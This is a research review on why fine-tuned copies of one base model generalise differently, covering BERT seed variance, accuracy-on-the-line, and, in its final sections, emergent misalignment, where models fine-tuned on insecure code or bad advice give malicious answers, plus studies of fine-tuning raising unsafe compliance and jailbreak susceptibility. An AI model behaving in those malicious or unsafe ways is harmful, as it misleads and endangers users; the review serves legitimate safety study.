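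The larger cluster's models did worse on some sentence pairs, such as "If the guard slept, the singer left" paired with "The guard slept", because a model has to detect grammatical units before it can wrongly treat them as entailed. The clusters differ in which shortcut their models use, so a developer who picks a copy for its good score on one part of HANS might get worse behaviour on another.

Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters when they fine-tuned BERT to detect duplicate questions and to judge whether sentences are grammatical, though outliers on the grammar task were extremely rare. They also tracked the duplicate-question copies during training. Copies near the border between clusters sometimes crossed it, but those deep inside a cluster moved closer to its centre. More training is therefore unlikely to fix a copy that has settled firmly on a shortcut, but a developer might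 be able to detect the shortcut early.

These results support the idea of separate minima, with two reservations. The clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, so their differences aren't limited to unfamiliar sentences. Earlier work on image classifiers also found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are linearly connected. Copies of one base model may all end up in the same low-loss region on some tasks and in any of several regions on others.

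### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from other distributions. The network with input weights [1, *a*], trained only on inputs with *x*₂ = 0, is an extreme case, because every value of *a* does equally well on such inputs.

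A more familiar explanation for failures in deployment is that the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a model that diagnoses skin lesions may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if this were the only cause, identically trained models should have the same defects. The BERT copies' errors on passive sentences fit that prediction quite well, but their results on swapped sentences do not.

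In one case, they pretrained BERT's larger version (340 million parameters) five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the resulting models twenty times to identify which person a pronoun refers to. All hundred fine-tuned models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. They then tested the models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, with enough context to determine the answer regardless of the pronoun's gender. They measured how much the probability a model gave to the person named by profession changed between "he" and "she", and correlated this change with the share of women in that profession in the United States.

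A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near 0. The hundred models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the rank correlation between this measure and ordinary test accuracy was 0.08, so a model's accuracy was almost no guide to how strongly it relied on stereotypes. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to have similar scores, so part of the difference was already present in the base models.

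The copy with the best ordinary test score may not be more accurate in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier from scratch 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images used to select them.

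His analysis can also be applied to BERT. If copies make errors independently, given how hard each example is, the variance of their test accuracy is

(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of test examples and *ε*ᵢ is the share of copies that get example *i* wrong. Two BERT copies disagree on 6.9% of MNLI labels, which implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 points. A hundred copies would then typically span up to 0.9 points, compared with the actual 1.2. Most of the small spread in MNLI scores could therefore be noise, although the accuracy difference between the two clusters suggests that some of it is real. Jordan found large, genuine differences between runs when the test data came from a different distribution, and the 66-point spread on swapped sentences is far too large to be this kind of noise.

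### What seeds change in recent language models

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining too would have made their models vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues later found that HANS results depend on the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public resource for more recent models, a suite of ten pretraining runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose training loss had spiked. Probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech also gave similar results.

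The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5 for the fully trained models. If four answer options are equally popular, two guessers would agree 25% of the time, and a kappa of 0.5 means agreeing on 62.5% of questions. The BERT copies' 93.1% agreement on three labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9. This comparison is rough, because small Pythia models often get these questions wrong, and models that make more errors have more chances to disagree. But it is consistent with separate pretraining runs producing less similar models than separate fine-tuning runs do.

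Agreement between pretraining runs also doesn't rise steadily as the models improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each of the same sizes, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token (a word or word fragment). For about the first 16 training steps, all the models spread their predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary. By step 256 they had become much more alike, because they had all learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text in different ways. Their prediction error fell throughout, even while they were diverging.

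After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they started. The models converged most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, the final models differed more than untrained ones. If this trend with size continues, much larger models may be more consistent across pretraining seeds, but 410 million parameters is far fewer than current frontier models have.

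Fine-tuning seeds can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination. They gave every model 440 unsafe instructions and recorded the share it carried out. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, even though neither dataset contained anything about safety, and the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama fine-tuned for four passes over the same data carried out between 73% and 82% of the instructions.

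Some of that nine-point range may come from randomness in how the models generated their answers. When Fraser and colleagues removed this randomness, scores still varied somewhat between seeds. The direction of the effect was therefore predictable from one copy to another, but its size was less predictable. These scores are averages, so they don't show whether the copies carried out the same instructions.

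A much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), tested 150 models. Across prompts, two models' refusal rates correlated at 0.984 when both were post-trained from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 when they shared only the pretraining data.

### Why might refusals agree when syntax does not?

Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, so the correlation of 0.984 and the result from the hundred BERT models each come from copies of one base model fine-tuned on the same data. Several things could explain why the two results look so different.

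The fine-tuning data may determine refusals more completely than they determine syntax. MNLI does little to train a model to use word order when two sentences share all their words, whereas safety training includes many examples of what to refuse. McCoy and colleagues expected training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena to reduce variation for the same reason. Fraser and colleagues provide weak support, since their fine-tuning data did not specify what to refuse and average safety varied with the seed.

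But the data can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues' models from separate pretraining runs also had identical safety training, yet their refusals matched less closely. It seems that the safety data didn't fully determine which requests the models refused, and that the shared pretrained weights determined most of the remaining cases in the same way each time. BERT's shared weights did not do this for swapped sentences. A direct test would add increasing numbers of swapped sentences to MNLI and measure how quickly the copies come to agree. Neither study did this, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

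How much copies differ may also depend on how close the base model is to a border between two strategies. In Yang and Park's small networks, the fine-tuning seed mattered mainly near the border between success and failure. BERT could be near such a border for word order, so that fine-tuning can easily lead to either strategy. The clusters fit this idea, as does the finding that HANS accuracy depends partly on the pretraining seed. If the idea is right, some pretraining runs of BERT should produce copies that nearly all use syntax, and others should produce copies that nearly all ignore it. This explanation of the contrast with refusals is also untested, and it would not explain why BERT is near a border for syntax when the newer models are mostly not near one for refusals.

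Another difference is that every BERT copy began fine-tuning with a new, randomly initialised classifier layer, while the post-training seed in the study of refusals changed only the order of the examples. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence on the effect of this layer in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters to answer "Yes" or "No" using the output layer they already had. Results on the shared-word part of HANS still varied widely between runs.

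So large variation doesn't require a randomly initialised classifier. But Mosbach and colleagues mostly used only 16 training examples per run, and different runs used different examples, which could easily cause variation too. The classifier may still have caused much of the variation in BERT. Fine-tuning BERT a hundred times with the same initial classifier, changing only the order of the examples, would show whether it did.

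Model size looks like a weaker explanation. McCoy and colleagues used a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters, but Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 or more in refusals between copies of one pretraining run at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Size might still matter for syntax, since Mosbach and colleagues found that larger models did better on HANS, and copies that all score close to 100% have little room to differ. Their experiment doesn't test whether larger copies differ less, because it didn't hold the training examples fixed while changing the seed. The newer models also differ from BERT in architecture and pretraining data, either of which could matter more than size.

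The two studies' results probably differ partly because they measured agreement differently. A correlation ignores differences in overall level. If one model refuses three prompts 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and another refuses them 70%, 40% and 10%, their refusal rates correlate perfectly. Copies could therefore differ in average safety, as the copies of Llama did, and still have a correlation near 1. Chang and colleagues also corrected their correlations for sampling noise, which raises them.

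A correlation is also high whenever some items are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. Even models with different pretraining data had refusal rates that correlated at 0.779. The BERT copies would look consistent by this standard too. If one copy had the lowest accuracy that any of the hundred had in each of the six main HANS categories, and another had the highest, their scores would correlate at about 0.95, even though the first would get 5% of the shared-word pairs right and the second 55%. This correlation uses category averages, and one over individual sentences would probably be lower. The figure of 66.2%, by contrast, comes from one of the most variable of HANS's thirty subcategories.

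Copies with nearly the same average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned thirty image classifiers from one pretrained model and tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies averaged 52.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, but two copies gave different answers on 25.3% of the images. They differed on 9.4% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

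Chang and colleagues used the same measure for copies of one pretraining run and for models from separate runs, so the measure cannot explain why the copies agree more. How much it contributes to the contrast with BERT is unknown. Researchers could find out by correlating the BERT copies' answers sentence by sentence, or by breaking refusals down into narrow categories and reporting the range for each, as McCoy and colleagues did for syntax.

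## Do related models lose accuracy in step when the data change?

They often do, in that a model's accuracy on familiar inputs predicts its average accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But this pattern comes mostly from comparing weak models with strong ones. It helps much less in choosing between two models with the same test score, and fine-tuned models don't always follow it.

### Accuracy on the line

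In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, with different architectures, seeds, training lengths and amounts of data. They tested each model on data from its training source and on data from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

Before plotting, they applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the points for many datasets fall close to a straight line:

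Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) ≈ *a* Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + *b*

Here Acc_ID and Acc_OOD are a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, a model that scores 84% on familiar data should score 69% on unfamiliar data, and one that scores 97.7% should score 93.3%. Both lose half a unit on the probit scale, but the first loses 15 percentage points and the second only about 4.

The fit can be extremely close. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and researchers followed its original procedure to collect a new test set, ImageNet-V2. Across 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy (*R*² = 0.996). In experiments on smaller images, changing the training length or the amount of data changed models' accuracy but kept them on the line.

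Fine-tuned models departed from the general trend on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras around the world. Its unfamiliar photographs come from cameras absent from the training data. Models pretrained on ImageNet and models trained only on iWildCam followed separate lines, and the fit was much closer for the pretrained models (*R*² = 0.881, against 0.536). Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, also affected the relationship. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints helped the pretrained models with new camera angles. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch.

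On some datasets, there is no linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, equivalent to guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed alone doesn't explain it.

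### Why would there be a line?

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which two classes of input are clouds of points centred on ***μ*** and −***μ***, with noise of size *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier that scores inputs along a direction ***θ*** of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(***θ*** · ***μ*** / *σ*). Suppose a distribution shift moves the centres to ±(*α****μ*** + *β****Δ***), where ***Δ*** is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the noise by *γ*. Substituting the new values gives

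Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = (*α*/*γ*) Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + (*β*/*γσ*) ***θ*** · ***Δ***

The first term is a straight line that all the classifiers share. The second differs between classifiers but is close to zero, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given ***θ***.

The line therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to the features the models use. Suppose *α* and *γ* are 1 and two classifiers both score 84% on familiar data. If the second term is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, their accuracies on unfamiliar data are 93% and 69%. Pretraining can also violate this assumption, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which would put pretrained models above the line.

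Shifts that involve the models' features are a practical concern because models can rely on spurious correlations. These are patterns, such as a link between an animal and daylight, that help on the training data but fail elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the line, so they argue that these datasets are poor tests of reliance on spurious correlations. If they are right, the line is common in benchmarks partly because of the shifts researchers chose to include.

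### What the trend leaves out

Models with the same in-distribution accuracy have the same predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, so any actual differences between them are departures from the line. A high *R*² doesn't guarantee that these departures are small, because it also depends on how widely the models vary in accuracy.

Suppose the out-of-distribution accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. If *R*² is 0.996, the departures from the line have a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 1 percentage point for models near 70% accuracy. If *R*² is 0.881, that standard deviation is 0.17, or about 6 points. If a researcher kept only the models with nearly equal test scores, the departures would be just as large, but *R*² would fall towards zero. The hundred BERT models' results on swapped sentences would form an almost vertical strip on such a plot.

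The trend is also based on accuracy averaged over inputs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset of these examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

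Such subsets were sometimes large. In a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

A trend can reverse on most of the data and still be positive overall. Suppose a weaker model is right for 70% of patients in a group that makes up three quarters of the data, and for 60% of the rest, while a stronger model is right for 68% and 90% of the same two groups. The stronger model is more accurate overall, at 73.5% compared with 67.5%, but less accurate for three quarters of the patients.

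Searching for bad subsets tends to exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't seem to have created it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the subsets of images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the problem varies a lot between datasets. In PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the images.

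Other behaviours may not follow accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 image classifiers could detect inputs unlike their training data. As in-distribution accuracy increased, average detection performance rose and then fell. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) also found large differences in detection between training methods that gave nearly equal accuracy on data with many wrong labels.

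### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Fitting the accuracy line requires labels for the unfamiliar data, which a deployer often doesn't have. In 2022, Baek and colleagues found a way around this that uses how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks tends to follow one with the same slope and intercept:

Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) ≈ *a* Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID) + *b*

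This is called agreement on the line. A tester needs at least three models, labelled familiar data and unlabelled examples of the new data. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of the familiar data and 69% of the new data, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. These figures give *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, so a model with 90% accuracy on the familiar data should get about 78% on the new data.

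The method works only if the models make different enough mistakes. If they make the same mistakes on the new data, they will keep agreeing while their accuracy falls, and the tester will underestimate the drop. This is a concern for models fine-tuned from one base.

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested it by fine-tuning groups of models from one base and varying one thing at a time: the random initial weights of the last layer, the order of the examples, or which 10% of the training data each model received. They trained only the last layer of the image models, keeping the base model frozen, but fine-tuned all the weights of the language models. The estimates were reliable only when the initial weights varied. The table shows their average error as a percentage of the true score.

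| What varied between models | Corrupted images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Training subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When only the order or the subset varied, the models shared more mistakes on unfamiliar data than a tester would expect from the accuracy trend. This is some of the best evidence that a shared base makes models fail alike. It also supports the suggestion that BERT's randomly initialised classifiers helped make its copies differ. But the initial classifier mattered less when Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, as the BERT study did, so it is unlikely to explain all the variation between those copies.

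Mixing models from different bases also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned versions of OPT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and several others lay on a single accuracy line, and the estimates were off by 1.6% to 6.6% on four question-answering shifts. The results excluded shifts where agreement didn't closely follow a line, including iWildCam and Camelyon17. A tester can check for this without labels, but Saxena and colleagues warn against relying on agreement alone. *ALSA* (2025), which estimates accuracy from a model's raw output scores, had an average error below 10% on every dataset in its comparison, but it isn't guaranteed to work in all conditions either.

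The single line for language models is surprising, because more recent work found that pretraining data matters a great deal. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses instead of accuracies, using over 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). A model's loss on one dataset predicted its loss on another through a curve of the form

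*L*_y ≈ *K* (*L*_x − *E*_x)^*κ* + *E*_y

where *E*_x and *E*_y are the lowest losses that models with that pretraining data can reach on the two datasets, and *K* and *κ* set the shape of the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, changed it only slightly.

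The two results may be compatible. Saxena and colleagues suspect that their models' pretraining datasets were too similar to produce separate lines, and fine-tuning on the same task could also have reduced the differences. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied models without fine-tuning and mostly report average losses. Their result therefore supports the general idea of a shared trend in language models, but it doesn't show whether related models still follow that trend after fine-tuning.

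### Robustness that comes and goes during fine-tuning

Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy lies above the level that the line predicts:

*ρ*(*f*) = Acc_OOD(*f*) − *β*(Acc_ID(*f*))

Here *β* is the accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts. If the line predicts 69% and a model gets 74%, its effective robustness is 5 percentage points. A model can have high effective robustness and still do badly if its accuracy on familiar data is low.

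*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Image models pretrained on large datasets rose above the line, peaked and then fell back towards it, while models trained from scratch stayed close to it throughout. The pretrained models' accuracy was still improving on both familiar and unfamiliar data as their effective robustness declined, so a developer who watched only those two scores would miss the decline.

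At their peak, these models also correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. Larger and more varied pretraining data produced higher peaks, which suggests that the advantage came from pretraining and that fine-tuning gradually removed it. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve it, but none maintained high effective robustness at high accuracy.

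After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one large model lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. Two models fine-tuned from the same base for different lengths of time may therefore differ in how their accuracy on familiar data relates to their accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the choice of test set affects whether the difference shows up.

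### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for this kind of accuracy loss. Developers often add a new last layer with random or zero weights to a pretrained network, then train all the weights together. While the last layer is still poor, training changes the layers below it to compensate, which mainly alters the features of inputs like those in the training data. The last layer becomes suited to these altered features, so it works less well on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less.

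A two-layer linear network shows how this happens. Suppose the right output is always *x*₁ + *x*₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal first layer, *W*₁ = [1, 1]. A developer adds a readout *W*₂ that starts at 0, and fine-tunes the network on the input (1, 0) with target 1. If only the readout is trained, it rises to 1, and the network also gives the right output for (0, 1).

If both layers can change, the second entry of *W*₁ stays at 1, because *x*₂ is 0 in training, which makes that entry's gradient 0. The first entry and the readout rise together until their product is 1. With very small training steps, they stop at about 1.27 and 0.79. The network is still right on (1, 0), but its output on (0, 1) is now 0.79 instead of 1.

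The remedy is to train only the last layer first, then all the weights. In the example, the readout reaches 1 in the first stage, so the error is already 0 and the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on image datasets, with six sources of familiar data and ten sets of unfamiliar data.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, unfamiliar data |
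|---|---|---|
| Train all the weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then all the weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training all the weights gave higher accuracy on familiar data than training only the last layer, but lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on the line would predict higher accuracy on both. The gap on unfamiliar data averaged 6.9 points, but it falls to about 5 without one dataset, in which models were fine-tuned on sketches and tested on other kinds of image. Those models got 55.5% with all the weights trained and 79.7% with only the last layer trained.

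Full fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both of which closely resemble the training data. This fits the theory, which applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Andreassen and colleagues used these two test sets for most of their experiments, which may explain why they found that training only the last layer made little difference to effective robustness.

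The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. In one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. This difference is small, though in the predicted direction, whereas in the linear example the features of unfamiliar inputs such as (0, 1) don't move at all. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to about 0.001, which supports the remedy more strongly than it supports the exact mechanism.

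Distortion could also make copies of one base model differ. If the readout in the example starts at 2 instead of 0, full fine-tuning still gives the right output on (1, 0), but the output on (0, 1) is 1.82 instead of 0.79. Training the readout first gives 1 from either starting value. If real networks behave similarly, copies should be more consistent on unfamiliar data when developers train the last layer first. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they ran each method three times on six of the unfamiliar test sets. On five of them, accuracy varied less between runs when they trained the last layer first.

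## Do models fine-tuned from one base on different data generalise alike?

Sometimes they do. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice also misbehaves on unrelated questions, apparently through some of the same internal components in all three cases. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also cause broad misbehaviour, but the internal change looks quite different.

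### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. This is called emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

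Turner and colleagues later built three datasets that pair ordinary questions with bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from each. A parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the answer recommends cryptocurrency. A first-time skydiver is told that extensive training is optional. A would-be blood donor is wrongly told that taking up exercise rules out donating for six months.

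Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the fine-tuned model eight harmless questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is coherent, which excludes gibberish. Emergent misalignment differs from a willingness to help with dangerous requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, ran a standard test of harmful requests on models fine-tuned on the financial data and saw no strong signal.

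The three advice datasets have similar average effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on each dataset. This model has already had some post-training, but it is the base model here because all three copies start from it. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, the medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

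### The case for a common mechanism

Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that separates a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones:

*v* = (mean activation over misaligned answers) − (mean activation over aligned answers)

They computed *v* for models fine-tuned on different datasets and compared the results by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. According to Li and colleagues, most of the cosines were above 0.8, whereas unrelated directions would usually have a cosine near 0. Haseeb and Tahir report that Soligo and colleagues suppressed misalignment in one model by using a direction from another.

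*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all of these models were fine-tuned from one released model. The result therefore shows that different datasets can change one starting point in similar ways, but it doesn't show that models with different bases converge. The models were also trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable update to them:

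*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many directions the update can use. In one rank-one model, the update had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction extracted from the activations. Two models with the same misalignment direction could therefore have quite different weight changes.

To explain the convergence, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for toxic characters that controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. They proposed that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that harmful fine-tuning data amplify the malicious ones. Different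 datasets would then have similar effects because they amplify the same existing features.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Amplifying individual features in well-behaved models raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate almost to its original level. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour, though it doesn't show that every harmful dataset changes behaviour through them.

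Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. For each of their three fine-tuned models, they copied the outputs of the 368 attention heads before layer 23 into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far each moved the layer 23 activations along the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were among the five that moved them furthest for all three models.

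Three random sets of five heads would share fewer than 0.001 heads on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But some heads might have a large effect on layer 23 regardless of the fine-tuning data. A better test is whether the heads affect what the models write, so while each fine-tuned model generated answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

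| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Misalignment fell much less in the medical model than in the other two, so its top five heads explain less of its behaviour. Two of the five heads replaced in each model are not in the shared set, so these results don't isolate the effect of the shared heads.

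For the shared heads, Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of all three from one fine-tuned model (the donor) into another (the target). They measured *S*, the target's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one, as the difference in average log-probability per token. The transfer ratio is

(*S* with donor's heads − *S* with original model's heads) / (*S* with target's own heads − *S* with original model's heads)

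A ratio of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect on this preference as the target's own, and 0 means they have the same effect as the original model's. With the financial model as target, average *S* was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical heads therefore recovered a bit over half the effect. Their ratio, averaged over prompts, was 0.59 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.81), the lowest of the six. The highest was 1.19 (0.78 to 1.67), with the sports model as donor and the medical model as target.

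These results suggest that the shared heads have similar functions in the three models. However, they come from one base model with 3 billion parameters, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. The fixed answers all came from the medical model, and the transfer test did not measure what the models write freely. The three datasets also share a format, in which a person asks for advice and gets a bad answer.

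### Different data, different directions

Li and colleagues tested whether the common direction also appears with data in other formats. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on several datasets and compared the misalignment directions. One dataset consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They rewrote some datasets as programming tasks with the same content, so a question about musical taste became a request to write a function that returns the speaker's favourite music.

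| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

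In these comparisons, format mattered more than subject. The directions for medical advice and musical taste match closely when both are in a conversational format, and more closely than the directions for the same medical content in two different formats.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice. If *v̂* is a direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation vector *h* gives

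*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*) *v̂*

Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model, which was fine-tuned from the same base, raised them to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that all misalignment had one direction could therefore make a model more misaligned by removing a direction found in another model.

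The increase is hard to explain. If *h* is (3, 4) and the medical direction is (1, 0), removing the perpendicular direction (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which leaves the medical component unchanged. With a cosine of −0.04, the insecure-code and medical directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the first should change medical misalignment very little. The insecure-code direction may also carry something that keeps the medical model's answers harmless, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The result also comes from a single pair of models in which misalignment was rare to begin with.

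The format of the data also affected the amount of misalignment. Across the models and datasets Li and colleagues tested, the code versions produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment on ordinary questions than the advice versions.

These findings are compatible with those of Soligo and colleagues and of Haseeb and Tahir, whose evidence for convergence comes largely from the three advice datasets. Repeating the search for shared heads with a model fine-tuned on insecure code would test whether the same three heads appear in models with different directions.

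### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that the base model represents as similar to the training data. To test this, they took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

where *h* is the starting model's activation vector at the end of the prompt and *μ* is the average of its activation vectors for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).

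They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, using six starting models. In all 12, prompts further from the training data got less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts getting more harmful answers from any model.

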